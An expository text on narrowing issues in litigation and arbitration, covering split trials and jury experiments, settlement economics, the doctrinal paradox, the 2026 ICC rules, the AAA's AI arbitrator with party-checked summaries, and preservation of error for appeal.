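The best issue to try first is one that is quick to try and likely to end the case. Specifically, it is the issue with the lowest ratio of trial days to the chance that deciding it ends the suit.

In the seller's suit for the price of the pumps, the buyer might claim that the seller released it from the debt and that the pumps failed to meet the rating. Suppose the release takes half a day to try and has a 20% chance of ending the case, while the rating takes three days and has a 50% chance. Dividing the days by the chance gives 2.5 for the release and 6 for the rating. Trying the release first takes 0.5 + 0.8 × 3 = 2.9 days on average, compared with 3 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 3.25 for trying the rating first. The release should go first even though the seller will probably win on it.

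Courts sometimes try damages first, which lawyers call reverse bifurcation. *Reverse Bifurcation* (2006) reports that judges have used it in thousands of cases, including nearly all those over asbestos and the diet-drug combination fen-phen. The liability stage rarely takes place, because the parties usually settle once they know what the claim is worth. In the worker's case, trying damages first would take 2 + *p*(3 + 0.5) days, where *p* is now the chance that liability still needs a trial. This is less than 4.25 days if *p* is below about 0.64, so a little over a third of the cases would have to settle after the damages verdict for this order to save time. Asbestos cases suit this order because, as Gensler notes, the amount of damages is usually what the parties dispute most.

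### The Chicago experiment

In 1959 Julius Miner, a federal judge in Chicago, persuaded his colleagues to adopt a local rule encouraging split trials in injury cases. He predicted it would save 28% to 32% of trial time. The court asked Hans Zeisel, of the University of Chicago, to measure the effect, and Zeisel and Thomas Callahan published their results in 1963.

Zeisel's *The Indirect Experiment* explains how the researchers avoided asking judges to toss a coin in each case to decide whether to split the trial. The court already assigned new cases to its judges at random, so each judge had a comparable mixture. The judges split trials as often as they liked, and some did so far more than others. Judges who split more often had shorter trials on average. From this pattern the researchers estimated that splitting would cut the average trial from 3.8 days to 3.0, or roughly 20%. Zeisel calls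 this conclusion tentative.

The formula gives the same saving when applied to the study's other findings. According to Gensler, damages took about 40% of a typical trial, and about half of the cases ended without a damages stage. With *L* = 3, *D* = 2, *p* = 0.5 and no repeated evidence, a five-day trial shrinks to four days on average.

Random assignment made the judges' cases comparable, but the judges could still differ in ways that affected trial length. A judge who often split trials may also have been stricter with long-winded lawyers, so his trials might have been short anyway. The study also had too few contract cases to show whether splitting would save time in a dispute like the one over the price of the pumps.

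Jack Weinstein, then a professor at Columbia, had warned that the savings could vanish if splitting discouraged settlement before trial. About 15 in 100 of the Chicago injury suits reached trial. Fifteen unitary trials at five days each take 75 days, and 18 split trials at 4.25 days each take 76.5, so three more trials per 100 suits would cancel the savings. The trial rate did not rise in Chicago, where 217 of 1,435 injury suits reached trial in the two years before the rule and 216 of 1,433 did in the two years after it.

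Records from the state courts of Cook County, which includes Chicago, give a smaller estimate. Gensler uses figures for 1959 to 1979, when the average trial lasted 6.3 days. When the parties had agreed to a split, a trial of liability alone averaged 3.8 days and a trial of damages alone 3.3. Both stages together would take 7.1 days, which implies about three quarters of a day of repetition. Splitting would save time if at least a quarter of trials ended after one stage, with a saving of 9% if 40% of them did and 19% if 60% did. These savings are projections, because nobody recorded how long cases with both stages took. Parties who agree to split a trial may also have unusual cases.

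Judges approve of split trials more than they use them. In a 1987 poll, 84% of the federal judges who had split a trial said it helped, but fewer than half had done so more than five times in the previous three years.

### How separation changes verdicts

Some of the time saved in Chicago came from plaintiffs losing more often. In unitary trials, 42% of plaintiffs won a verdict and another 24% settled during the trial. In split trials, 12% won a verdict and 32% settled. The judges chose which trials to split, so the cases may have differed in strength, but experiments with mock juries also suggest that splitting a trial hurts plaintiffs.

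In a study published in 1990, Irwin Horowitz and Kenneth Bordens played a four-hour recording of an invented trial, with slides, to 66 six-person juries. The plaintiffs claimed that a chemical company's pollution had made them ill. Some juries heard all the evidence before deciding anything, while others heard and decided one issue at a time. All the juries that heard everything first found the company liable, compared with 74.3% of the others. The gap was widest among juries that had to decide only causation, where 87.5% of those that had heard the entire case found for the plaintiffs, compared with 25% of those that had heard only the causation evidence. These percentages suggest groups of about eight juries, so the difference may be seven juries against two.

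This may be because juries that knew about the plaintiffs' injuries treated them as evidence that the chemicals were to blame, as recordings of the deliberations show. However, plaintiffs who won received more on average in split trials, $429,000 instead of $274,000. One explanation is that jurors who doubt liability compromise on a low award when they decide everything together. In a split trial, those doubts may end the case, so the low award never enters the average.

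Stephan Landsman and colleagues found a similar trade-off in 1998, using a videotaped trial modelled on an asbestos suit. They separated punitive damages, an extra sum meant to punish the defendant, from the rest of the case. Participants who decided alone found the defendant liable 55.2% of the time in unitary trials and 42.8% in split ones. Among these participants, plaintiffs with a weak case in a unitary trial did slightly better than plaintiffs with a stronger case in a split trial. When participants deliberated as juries, the format did not change the liability verdicts, though unitary juries deadlocked more often. Once a defendant had lost on liability, splitting made punitive damages more likely (92% instead of 75.3%) and larger. Even counting the cases it won, the defendant's average loss was higher in the split trials.

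Splitting may also make awards more predictable. In another experiment, with 59 mock juries, deciding compensation and punishment separately reduced the variation in compensation between juries that heard the same case and made extremely high awards less common.

Brian Bornstein's experiment, which Gensler describes, shows that hearing about injuries can affect how jurors decide liability. Mock jurors considered a claim that a birth control pill had caused a woman's ovarian cancer. Half read that doctors had caught the cancer early, and the other half read that she would probably die young. Both groups read the same evidence about the drug company's conduct, but jurors in the second group were almost twice as likely to find for the woman. A split trial would have kept the prognosis from both groups until they had decided liability.

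Legal scholars have long disagreed about whether removing this effect is an improvement. Lewis Mayers thought in the 1930s that juries should apply the law as it stood, and that legislators would then have to change it if the results were harsh. Weinstein valued juries for softening harsh rules. At the time, an injured worker who had been slightly careless could lose his entire claim. Juries often found for such plaintiffs anyway and reduced the award, which is harder to do when the jury must rule on liability before it considers money. Most American states have since allowed juries to openly reduce awards for a plaintiff's carelessness, which weakens this objection to split trials in ordinary injury suits.

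Some real split trials have favoured plaintiffs. White (2002), in *Explaining the Flood of Asbestos Litigation*, studied asbestos trials from 1987 to 2002 and found that splitting nearly tripled the plaintiffs' expected return from trial. Judges typically stopped after the first stage and told the parties to negotiate. In a 2002 West Virginia trial, the jury found a company liable and set punitive damages at three times any compensation. The judge then sent the company to negotiate with 4,000 plaintiffs whose losses no jury had assessed. A company in that position has strong reasons to pay, even to people who might recover little at trial.

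### Cheaper trials and more lawsuits

Landes (1993), in *Sequential Versus Unitary Trials*, points out that when trials cost less, more people will find it worth suing. Settlement also becomes less likely, because both sides have less to save by avoiding a trial. The total cost of litigation can therefore rise even though each dispute costs less to try.

Suppose the worker has an even chance of proving liability and would then recover $90,000. Each side would spend $30,000 on the liability evidence and $20,000 on the damages evidence. In a unitary trial, the worker expects to recover $45,000 but spends $50,000, so he does not sue. In a split trial, he spends the $20,000 on damages evidence only if he wins on liability. His expected costs fall to $40,000, so he sues for an expected gain of $5,000.

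The effect differs where the loser pays both sides' costs, as is broadly true in England. De Mot's *Sequential Trials and the English Rule* shows that under this rule only the plaintiff benefits from the split. A worker who loses on liability avoids paying for two sets of lawyers to argue about damages. The seller gains nothing, because if it had won a unitary trial, the worker would have paid those costs anyway.

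| Expected result in the worker's case | Worker, unitary | Worker, split | Seller, unitary | Seller, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each side pays its own costs | loses $5,000 | gains $5,000 | loses $95,000 | loses $85,000 |
| The loser pays all costs | loses $5,000 | gains $15,000 | loses $95,000 | loses $95,000 |

Under either rule, the gap between the least the worker should accept and the most the seller should pay shrinks from $100,000 to $80,000. When each side pays its own costs, both amounts change. When the loser pays, only the worker's minimum rises, so settlements become more expensive for sellers.

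These calculations assume that both sides know the same facts. Chen, Chien and Chu (1997), in *Sequential versus Unitary Trials with Asymmetric Information*, drop that assumption and study what happens when the first stage reveals private information. If the seller learns in the liability stage that the worker is a convincing witness, the seller may offer more before the second stage, so a split can also encourage settlement. The Chicago figures show no change in settlements before trial, so they do not support Landes's concern, but they cover only one court over four years.

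The calculations also assume that each side spends a fixed amount. In *Are Sequential Trials Really Better than Unitary Trials?*, De Mot, Luppi and Parisi (2015) let the parties choose how much to spend and find that sequential trials give defendants a structural advantage. If evenly matched parties would each spend $25,000 fighting over $100,000 at the last stage, the plaintiff expects to gain $25,000 from reaching that stage and the defendant expects to lose $75,000. The defendant therefore has three times as much at stake in the first stage and will spend more to win it. De Mot and colleagues conclude that neither format is always better.

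The asbestos plaintiffs in White's study gained from split trials, so other pressures on a defendant can outweigh this advantage. The study also suggests another way splitting can produce more lawsuits. Judges adopted split trials to clear crowded dockets, but the generous settlements that followed encouraged lawyers to file more claims in the same courts.

### Two elements at 60%

The worker has to prove both that the pump was defective and that the defect caused the accident. If the evidence makes each element 60% likely and the two are independent, the conjunction problem arises because the chance that both are true is only 36%. If the seller concedes the defect to save the cost of engineers, only causation remains and the chance rises to 60%. If the worker should win only when his whole claim is more likely true than false, the seller should win before the concession and lose after it,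 even though nobody has learned anything new about the pump.

Under the usual jury instruction, the worker wins with or without the concession, because each element meets the standard on its own. But if the probabilities are right, juries that follow the instruction will reach the wrong result in 64 of every 100 such suits.

Applying the standard to the claim as a whole would correct this, but it would also discourage the parties from narrowing their disputes. A plaintiff with two equally strong elements would have to prove each to about 71%, and one with three, to about 79%. Defendants would have a reason to contest every element, however well proved, because conceding one would raise the probability of the whole claim.

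Independence is also a strong assumption. A crack in the pump's casing would be evidence of both a defect and the cause of the accident. If each element is 60% likely, the chance that both are true can be anywhere from 20% to 60%, depending on how they are related. A jury that hears about the two elements in separate trials may have trouble seeing the connection.

Some scholars deny that legal proof works by multiplying probabilities. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, whose 1977 book *The Probable and the Provable* made the problem well known, argued that a combined claim can be as well proved as its weakest part. Kevin Clermont, a law professor, later defended a similar rule using fuzzy logic, in which statements can be true to a degree. On this view, the worker's claim scores 0.6 both before and after the seller's concession. But a claim with ten independent elements, each at 0.6, also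 scores 0.6. If those numbers are ordinary probabilities, all ten elements are true less than 1% of the time.

Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo argue that juries compare the explanations the two sides offer and choose the more plausible one. The worker's evidence leaves four possible accounts:

| Account | Probability |
|---|---|
| Defective pump, and the defect caused the accident | 0.36 |
| Defective pump, but something else caused the accident | 0.24 |
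| Sound pump, though the alleged defect would have caused such an accident | 0.24 |
| Sound pump, and the alleged defect would not have caused it | 0.16 |

The worker's account is the most likely of the four, so he wins if the seller must defend one of the others. This matches how trials usually go, since a defendant with no explanation of its own tends to do badly. But the seller can fairly reply that it is not liable under any of the other three accounts, which have a combined probability of 0.64. The answer depends on how finely one divides the accounts, and the same is true in AI debates.

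Under either theory, the seller's concession does not change who should win this suit. But if the probability of the entire claim is what matters, a concession made only to save money can turn a claim that should fail into one that should succeed.

### When the votes on the issues contradict the votes on the result

Separate decisions cause a different problem when several people decide together. Suppose three judges hear the worker's case without a jury.

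| | Was the pump defective? | Would the alleged defect have caused the accident? | Should the seller pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The seller wins two to one if the judges vote on the result, but the worker wins if they vote on each issue and combine the answers, because two judges accept each element. The outcomes differ even though no judge has reasoned badly or changed their mind. Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox, following work by Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager.

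A split trial commits the court to voting issue by issue. Once the panel has ruled two to one that the pump was defective, Judge C has to assume that it was when considering causation. Judge C then votes for the worker on causation, and the seller has to pay although two of the three judges believe it should not.

Something very similar happened in the US Supreme Court in *Arizona v. Fulminante* (1991), a murder case in which the justices had to decide whether the defendant's confession was coerced and, if so, whether using it at trial was harmless. Four justices thought the confession was voluntary, and a fifth, Justice Scalia, thought it was coerced but harmless, so five of the nine had reason, on their own views, to uphold the conviction. But five justices, including Scalia, had found the confession coerced, and Justice Kennedy, one of the four who disagreed, accepted their ruling to give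 the lower court a clear instruction. He then joined the justices who thought the error was not harmless, and Fulminante won a new trial.

Unanimous juries avoid the paradox, because if all the jurors accept both elements, they all accept the claim. Some American states let a civil jury decide by a vote of ten to two. Two jurors might then reject the defect and two others reject causation, so each element passes with ten votes but only eight jurors think the seller should pay. Some states therefore require the same ten jurors to agree on every issue, but others do not.

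Voting by issue can be more accurate than voting on the result. Suppose each of the three judges has a 70% chance of being right about each element, independently of the others. If the worker's claim is sound, voting by issue reaches the right result about 61% of the time and voting on the result only about 49%, because a judge who errs on either element then votes against him. If one element is false, voting by issue wrongly makes the seller pay about 17% of the time, compared with 11% for voting on the result. Which method is better depends on which mistake is worse and what share of the claims that reach trial are sound.

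### Judging the whole story

Treating the elements as separate questions also assumes that people can judge them that way. The psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie, who studied jurors in criminal cases, concluded that jurors organise the evidence into a story instead of tallying it element by element. According to their story model, which Gensler summarises, jurors begin building an account of what happened as soon as the trial starts. They prefer an account that covers most of the evidence and is complete, consistent and plausible, then choose the verdict that fits it best.

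Jurors also supply much of the story themselves. In one study, only 55% of the actions, motives and goals in jurors' accounts came from the testimony, and the jurors inferred the rest. The order of the evidence also affects verdicts. When the prosecution presented its evidence in story order and the defence called its witnesses in the usual way, 78% of mock jurors convicted. When the two sides switched methods, 31% did. These findings help to explain the Supreme Court's reluctance in *Old Chief* to make prosecutors replace their evidence with bare admissions.

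If jurors think in stories, a trial about causation alone may give them too little to build one from. Bordens and Horowitz found signs of this in their study of the pollution trial. Juries that heard the whole case generally built stories, but those that heard causation, liability and damages separately relied more on cruder ideas, such as a powerful company against ordinary people. Gensler replies that the study used an unusually abstract question and split the trial into three. Jurors build large stories out of smaller episodes, and a jury can understand an episode such as "what happened to the pump on 3 March" without hearing about the worker's hospital bills.

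Splitting might even help jurors build their stories. They would have less evidence to remember, and each witness would cover one subject at a time instead of jumping from the accident to the medical treatment. But Landsman's team tested how well participants remembered the testimony and found no difference between the formats. Gensler objects that the participants heard less than three hours of evidence, and that the advantage should appear in trials that last for days. That is plausible, but the claim that splitting improves understanding still has no experimental support.

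Courts have worried about "sterile" trials, in which jurors decide a technical question without understanding what depends on it. In the Bendectin litigation of the 1980s, families claimed that a drug for morning sickness had caused birth defects. The judge had the jury decide first whether the drug could cause them, and kept visibly deformed plaintiffs and all children under ten out of the courtroom. The jury found for the manufacturer, so 844 cases needed no further trial. The appeals court acknowledged the risk of a sterile trial but upheld the verdict, partly because the judge had reminded the jurors that there were people on both sides of the case.

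Gensler suggests letting plaintiffs present limited evidence about their injuries in the first stage, so that jurors understand how important the question is. The worker might describe the accident and his months in hospital, with the doctors and accountants testifying later. But a short description of a woman's prognosis was enough to change the minds of Bornstein's jurors about liability, so even this evidence could bring back the sympathy that the split was supposed to exclude. It would also lengthen the first stage and reduce the time that splitting saves.

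## Issue narrowing in arbitration

A judge's power to split a trial comes from the state, but arbitrators get their powers from the parties. If the pump contract sends disputes to arbitration, the seller and the buyer can agree on almost any procedure, including one in which the arbitrators decide from documents alone, without a hearing. Usually they adopt an institution's rules and let the arbitrators settle the details, but the arbitrators must still respect whatever the parties have agreed. The International Chamber of Commerce's *2026 Arbitration Rules* (2026), published for business disputes, also require the tribunal to hold a hearing if either party asks for one.

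The other difference is what happens after a mistake. Under the same rules, every award is binding and the parties waive any recourse against it that they can legally waive, so a wrong finding about the pumps usually stands. In most countries, however, the parties cannot waive the right to a fair procedure. If the tribunal refuses to hear the engineers because it considers the pressure rating a side issue, the loser may persuade a court to set the award aside. An award is therefore more likely to be set aside if the arbitrators wrongly exclude an issue than if they decide it wrongly.

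### Terms of reference

For about a century, the ICC required terms of reference, a document signed early in the case that recorded the claims and often the issues to be decided. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *What are Terms of Reference in the ICC Rules of Arbitration* traces them to French law between the two world wars, which allowed people to send only existing disputes to arbitration. By signing the terms, parties who had earlier promised to arbitrate future disputes agreed to arbitrate one that already existed.

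Under the 2021 ICC arbitration rules, reproduced on the legal website lexmea, each case needed a document called the terms of reference. Besides names, addresses and the place of arbitration, it had to summarise each party's claims and the relief it wanted, with amounts where possible. It also had to list the issues to be decided, unless the tribunal thought a list inappropriate. The tribunal wrote the document and the parties signed it. If a party refused, the ICC Court, an administrative body that supervises the cases, could approve it instead. After that, no party could add a claim without the tribunal's permission.

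The restriction covered new claims but not new arguments. Once the terms were in place, the pump seller could still offer a new reading of "rated to 10 bar" to support its claim for the price, but it would have needed permission to add a claim for profits lost on another contract.

The ICC no longer requires terms of reference for arbitrations that begin on or after 1 June 2026, unless the parties have agreed to use an earlier version of the rules. Tribunals may still draw them up if they find them useful. The deadline for new claims is now the first case management conference, a meeting about procedure that the tribunal must hold within 30 days of receiving the file. A party that wants to add a claim later needs permission from the tribunal, which considers the nature of the claim, the stage of the case and the extra cost.

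For some time, tribunals and parties had increasingly left a detailed list of issues out of the Terms of Reference because they wanted room for the case to develop (ICC, 2026). The law firm Hausfeld's *The 2026 revised ICC Arbitration Rules* adds that the parties often disagreed about the scope of the list. The tribunal had 30 days to prepare the Terms and often needed another 30. According to the Swiss firm Homburger, the signing requirement caused delays when a party was obstructive or absent. Clifford Chance (2026) reports that many users thought the Terms added cost without materially narrowing the dispute.

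Since 2017, the ICC's faster procedure for smaller cases has made terms of reference optional, and tribunals have chosen to write them in fewer than 25 of more than 1,000 such cases. This suggests that few arbitrators thought the terms saved more time than they took. It does not show that the terms were useless in large cases, because arbitrators in small cases with short timetables have good reason to skip a step.

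The new deadline for adding claims will probably lead parties to write longer opening documents, much as the final pretrial order leads to long lists of issues in American courts. The ICC suggests that parties state their claims as fully as possible at the start. Such a deadline keeps a dispute from growing, but it gives parties no reason to drop existing claims.

### Lists of issues and schedules

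A list of issues works better later, when the parties have seen each other's evidence. The Kluwer article describes the practice of an Australian state supreme court, which asked the parties to agree on a series of yes-or-no questions in logical order. Writing the questions sometimes led lawyers to abandon weak arguments. The order also showed which questions the court could skip. For the pumps, the list might be:

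1. Does the contract require 10 bar in continuous use?
2. If so, did the pumps fall short of it?
3. If they did, was the buyer's installation the cause?

If the answer to the first question is no, and nobody disputes that the pumps held 10 bar for a minute, the tribunal can stop there. If it starts with the third question, it may spend a week on pipework that doesn't affect the outcome.

Building lawyers in England use a Scott schedule for disputes about many small defects. Each row of this table contains one complaint, with the two sides' positions next to each other and often a blank column for the tribunal's decision. Arbitrators have adopted the format widely. It is named after an official referee, the type of judge who once heard construction cases in England.

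Suppose all forty pumps have something wrong with them, according to the buyer, and it wants to deduct the cost from the price of $100,000. The schedule might contain these rows:

| Buyer's complaint | Deduction sought | Seller's answer | Left for the tribunal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two pumps arrived with cracked casings | $5,000 | Admitted, amount agreed | Nothing |
| Six pumps burst at 8 bar | $15,000 | They burst because the buyer installed them badly; amount agreed | The cause |
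| The other 32 hold 10 bar for a minute but only 8.5 bar all day | $80,000 | True, but the contract requires only a brief peak; amount agreed | The meaning of the contract |
| Paint flaked off twenty pumps | $2,000 | The paint is sound, and repainting would cost $400 | Whether it flaked, and the cost |

The third row is worth far more than the others combined, and the tribunal can probably decide it by reading the contract and perhaps hearing how the trade uses the phrase. Engineers need to testify only about the six burst pumps. The tribunal will probably suggest that the parties split the difference on the last row, because a paint expert would cost more than $2,000.

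A schedule can hide connections between rows. The deductions add up to $102,000, which is more than the buyer agreed to pay for all the pumps. If the buyer wins the first three rows, it has recovered the full price of every pump and should not also get money to repaint them. The cracked casings might also be evidence that the seller used poor steel, which would help explain why six other pumps burst. The seller admitted the cracks, so they are no longer on the list of issues, but the tribunal still needs to know about them to decide the second row.

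The Redfern schedule, named after the English arbitrator Alan Redfern, applies the same idea to requests for documents. If the buyer wants the factory's pressure logs for March, it describes them in the first column and explains in the second why they matter to the outcome. The seller gives its objection in the third, perhaps that the logs contain trade secrets, and the tribunal rules in the last. The tribunal can then decide fifty requests in an afternoon without reading a separate exchange of letters for each.

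Both kinds of schedule have the same weakness as the German Basisdokument, because lawyers can paste their whole case into the boxes. Some Redfern schedules run to hundreds of pages.

### Splitting investor-state cases

In investor-state arbitration, a foreign investor brings a claim against a government, usually under a treaty that protects investments. Governments often reply that the treaty does not cover the investor or the investment, so the tribunal has no jurisdiction. The tribunal can hear that objection first and reach the merits only if the objection fails.

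Many of these cases take place at the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), part of the World Bank Group. Its 2022 rules require a tribunal to consider whether a split would materially reduce time and cost, whether the first stage could dispose of all or a substantial part of the dispute, and whether the questions are too closely connected to separate.

In *Philip Morris v. Australia*, which ran under a different set of rules, a split ended the case. The tobacco company claimed that Australia's law on plain cigarette packaging violated an investment treaty with Hong Kong. The tribunal heard Australia's preliminary objections first. In December 2015 it dismissed the claim because the company had moved its Australian business under a Hong Kong firm when the dispute was already foreseeable. The arbitrators never had to decide whether the packaging law violated the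 treaty, but the case still took four years.

The available statistics do not show that splitting usually saves time. In 2011, the arbitrator Lucy Greenwood compared finished ICSID cases and found that those with a separate jurisdiction stage took longer on average than those without one. The split may not have caused the delay, because tribunals do not choose cases for splitting at random, and a case with a serious objection to jurisdiction may be complicated in other ways.

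The result is still plausible because, as with split trials in court, a case that survives the first stage takes longer overall. Suppose an unsplit case takes four years, a separate jurisdiction stage takes a year and a half, and a case that survives that stage takes five years in total. Splitting then saves time on average only if the objection succeeds more than about 29% of the time. ICSID tribunals find that they lack jurisdiction in roughly one in five of the disputes they decide, so with these invented durations, a tribunal should split the case only if the objection looks stronger than usual.

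### Early determination

Arbitrators can also reject a hopeless claim or defence without a full hearing, as courts do through summary judgment. The main arbitration rules differ in how weak the claim or defence must be.

Under Article 30 of the 2026 ICC rules, a party can ask for early determination of a claim or defence that is "manifestly without merit" or manifestly outside the tribunal's jurisdiction. ICC guidance had recognised this power since 2017. According to the ICC (2026), tribunals have mostly allowed these applications when they raised only legal questions and needed little or no evidence, or when a party had left out an essential legal element of its claim. Tribunals have refused them when the answer required substantial analysis, such as when they needed expert evidence on foreign law to decide whether a clause was valid. The test is whether the claim or defence would fail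 even if the facts behind it were true. English judges once applied the same test to a demurrer.

The 2025 rules of the Singapore International Arbitration Centre (SIAC) include two procedures for narrowing disputes. Early dismissal covers claims and defences that are manifestly without legal merit or manifestly outside the tribunal's jurisdiction. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke notes that it resembles the ICC procedure. Preliminary determination lets the tribunal give a final answer to any single issue before the rest, even when neither side's position is weak, if the parties agree or this is likely to save time and money.

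English law uses a lower threshold. The Arbitration Act 2025 added section 39A to the main English statute on arbitration, for cases that began on or after 1 August 2025. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, a tribunal can make a summary award if a party has no real prospect of succeeding on a claim, a defence or a particular issue. The wording comes from the test English courts use for summary judgment, but omits the courts' exception for cases that should go to trial for some other compelling reason. Many arbitrators already believed their general duty to avoid unnecessary delay allowed them to do this, but hesitated to try. The express power makes it harder for the losing party to argue that the tribunal acted without authority.

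If the buyer of the pumps refuses to pay because the delivery driver was rude, a tribunal under any of these rules can assume that he was rude and reject the defence. The rules can lead to different results if the buyer argues instead that the contract requires 10 bar all day, and the seller replies that everyone in the trade understands "rated" to mean a brief peak. An ICC tribunal would probably refuse early determination because it would need evidence about the trade. An English tribunal could decide the point summarily if the contract defined the word and the definition left the seller no realistic answer. In Singapore, the tribunal could hear the trade evidence and settle the meaning first, even if both readings were reasonable.

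How much any of these procedures saves depends on when it is used. The ICC warns that an application made after the parties have exchanged documents may only add cost. But the tribunal knows least about the case early on, and a claim that looks weak then may depend on a document the other side has not yet disclosed.

### Omitted issues and extra issues

A party that cannot reopen the facts in court may still argue that the tribunal answered the wrong questions.

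Under section 68 of the English Arbitration Act 1996, a court can send an award back or set it aside if the tribunal failed to deal with all the issues put to it and this caused substantial injustice. Suppose the seller blamed the buyer's installation for the six burst pumps, and the award rejects the seller's claim to the price of those pumps without mentioning installation. The seller has a good complaint unless the tribunal found that the pumps would have burst however the buyer installed them, because that finding settles the installation issue. English courts also distinguish an issue from the arguments about it, so a tribunal need not answer every argument.

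The ICC rules provide a cheaper remedy for some omissions. Within 30 days of receiving the award, a party can ask the tribunal for an additional award on a claim that it did not decide. The remedy covers only claims, so it would not help a party whose argument about installation went unanswered.

A tribunal that decides too much also puts its award at risk. The New York Convention, the treaty under which most countries enforce foreign awards, lets a court refuse to enforce an award that deals with a dispute the parties did not submit to arbitration. National courts can set awards aside on similar grounds. In *CAJ v CAI* (2021), Singapore's Court of Appeal upheld a decision to set aside part of an award in a dispute over construction delays. The tribunal had reduced the damages by accepting a defence that the contractors first raised in their closing submissions, when the other side no longer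 had a fair chance to answer it.

Terms of reference helped with this second danger. According to the Kluwer article, a detailed record of the issues virtually eliminates the claim that the tribunal went beyond its task. King & Spalding, a law firm, notes that courts could use the terms as an agreed snapshot of the dispute, but under the 2026 rules will have to look at the parties' written submissions and the tribunal's procedural orders instead. Those submissions can be very long, which may give a losing party more room to argue about what it asked the tribunal to decide.

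A detailed list also has a drawback for the tribunal. If it contains 30 questions and the award answers 28, the losing party can complain about the other two. A careful tribunal will state that its answer to question one makes question two unnecessary, but answering both is safest, so the arbitrators end up doing work that the list was meant to save.

Arbitrators often admit late evidence, grant extensions and refuse early determination because they fear a challenge to their award, a caution that arbitration lawyers call "due process paranoia". The fear is probably exaggerated, since English courts, for example, uphold few challenges under section 68 of the Arbitration Act 1996. But the caution makes sense for the individual arbitrator, because the parties pay for a week of unnecessary evidence, while a successful challenge damages the arbitrator's own reputation.

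The parties can reduce this fear by agreeing to a narrow procedure in advance. Watson Farley & Williams notes that parties who choose the ICC's fastest procedure may find it harder to complain later about irregularities, depending on the law at the place of arbitration. Parties agree to a procedure at the start more readily than they concede a disputed point, because neither side yet knows which issue it will want to keep.

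### An AI arbitrator that asks the parties to check its summary

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) offers an "AI Arbitrator" that identifies the issues in a dispute and drafts the award. It became available in November 2025 for two-party construction disputes that a tribunal can decide on documents alone, and both parties must agree to use it. Mayer Brown (2025) reports that the AAA trained it on more than 1,500 construction awards, and that the documents-only rule excludes cases that depend on a witness's credibility.

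Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), the respondent answers ten business days after the claimant files its case, and the claimant has another ten to reply. The software summarises the parties' claims, evidence and legal authorities, and the parties can review and comment on the summaries. The software then drafts an award with brief reasons. A human arbitrator may approve, edit or rewrite any part before signing it, normally within five business days of the deadline for the parties' comments.

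The American Arbitration Association's online guide *AI Arbitrator* describes two rounds of checking. In the first, each party confirms or corrects the software's descriptions of that party's filings. In the second, the software summarizes the case, including the positions, the key issues and a timeline, and the parties send comments on the summary to the human arbitrator. The human arbitrator then confirms the structure that the software will use for its legal analysis, according to National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026).

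In the pump case, the software might summarise the seller's position as "the pumps met the rating" and omit its argument that bad installation caused the bursting. The seller can point out the omission before anyone decides anything. This guards directly against omitted issues and costs less than asking a court to send the award back. When the seller approves the corrected summary, it confirms only that the summary states its case accurately, and the buyer has not accepted anything. Unlike American pleading rules, the rules also don't treat a party's silence as agreement with the other side's assertions.

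The parties do not see the software's analysis of the key issues or the draft award. If the software lists the installation issue correctly but reasons badly about it, only the human arbitrator can catch the error. How often the arbitrator catches such errors depends on how closely they read the underlying documents when the draft already looks finished.

The AAA, which sells the service, claims cost savings of 35% to 45% and a 20% to 25% shorter process compared with ordinary documents-only construction cases. It describes these figures as early results, and its guide does not give the number of cases or explain how it made the comparison. Troutman Pepper Locke treats them as expected savings. Some of the time saved may come from the short fixed deadlines, which a human arbitrator could impose without software. The figures also do not measure whether the awards were correct or how often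 the parties found mistakes in the summaries. The latter would be especially useful for judging whether the checking stage catches real errors or the parties simply click through it.

Akin's *International Arbitration* raises the possibility that a losing party will still make the usual claim that the tribunal exceeded its powers, in this case by relying on the tool. The AAA's rules address this by requiring both parties to consent to a procedure in which the software makes a preliminary decision and a human arbitrator reviews and finalises it. But if the arbitrator signs the draft without really reviewing it, the losing party can argue that it did not agree to a decision made that way.

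## Appeals confined to specific points of error

An arbitrator's mistake about the pumps will usually stand, but the loser of an American trial can normally appeal once. The appellant, the party that appeals, must name each point of error, a specific mistake it says the trial court made. It must normally have raised the mistake while the trial judge could still correct it, a requirement called preservation. It must also show the mistake from the record, which consists of the parties' filings, the exhibits and the court transcript.

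These limits keep most of a case out of the appeal. In *Eiser v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp* (Supreme Court of Pennsylvania, 2007), a suit over a smoker's death, the parties had marked some 4,000 exhibits for trial and the judges had issued more than 150 written orders. The plaintiffs' lawyer listed 24 possible errors for the appeal and argued eight. Chapper and Hanson's *Understanding Reversible Error in Criminal Appeals* (1989) counted almost 3,800 issues in about 1,750 criminal appeals in five state courts, or roughly two per appeal.

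### One test report, from objection to appeal

Suppose the pump suit goes to a jury in a federal court. A week after delivery, the buyer sent two pumps to a laboratory, as it did with all new equipment, and the laboratory reported that both fell below 10 bar within an hour. When the buyer's lawyer offers the report as evidence, the seller's lawyer objects that it is hearsay, an out-of-court statement by someone the jury cannot hear questioned. The buyer's lawyer replies that the law makes an exception for routine business records. The judge agrees with the seller and does not let the jury see the report.

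Rule 103 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, reproduced in Indiana University's *Rule 103. Rulings on Evidence*, determines who can challenge the judge's ruling on appeal. If the judge had admitted the report, the seller could have appealed that ruling only because it had objected in time and stated a specific ground. A hearsay objection would not preserve an argument that the laboratory used a faulty gauge. Since the judge excluded the report, the buyer can appeal the exclusion only if it tells the judge what the report would have shown, which is called an offer of proof, or if that was obvious from the context.

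The buyer's lawyer should make the offer of proof where the jury cannot hear, as the UNC School of Government's *Rulings on Evidence [Rule 103]* (2021) advises North Carolina judges and lawyers. Otherwise the jurors would learn what the report says from the argument over whether to admit it. The offer gives the judge a chance to reconsider and shows the appeal court what evidence the jury did not see. Once the judge has ruled definitively, the lawyer need not raise the matter again.

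A lawyer who makes no offer of proof can lose the point on appeal. Carlton Fields' *Excluded Evidence* describes *Triesch v. Triesch* (2016), in which a Texas woman tried to overturn a settlement by showing that her husband had lied during the mediation. The trial court excluded the evidence because the law made mediation confidential. The appeal court agreed, and added that she had waived the point anyway by making no offer of proof.

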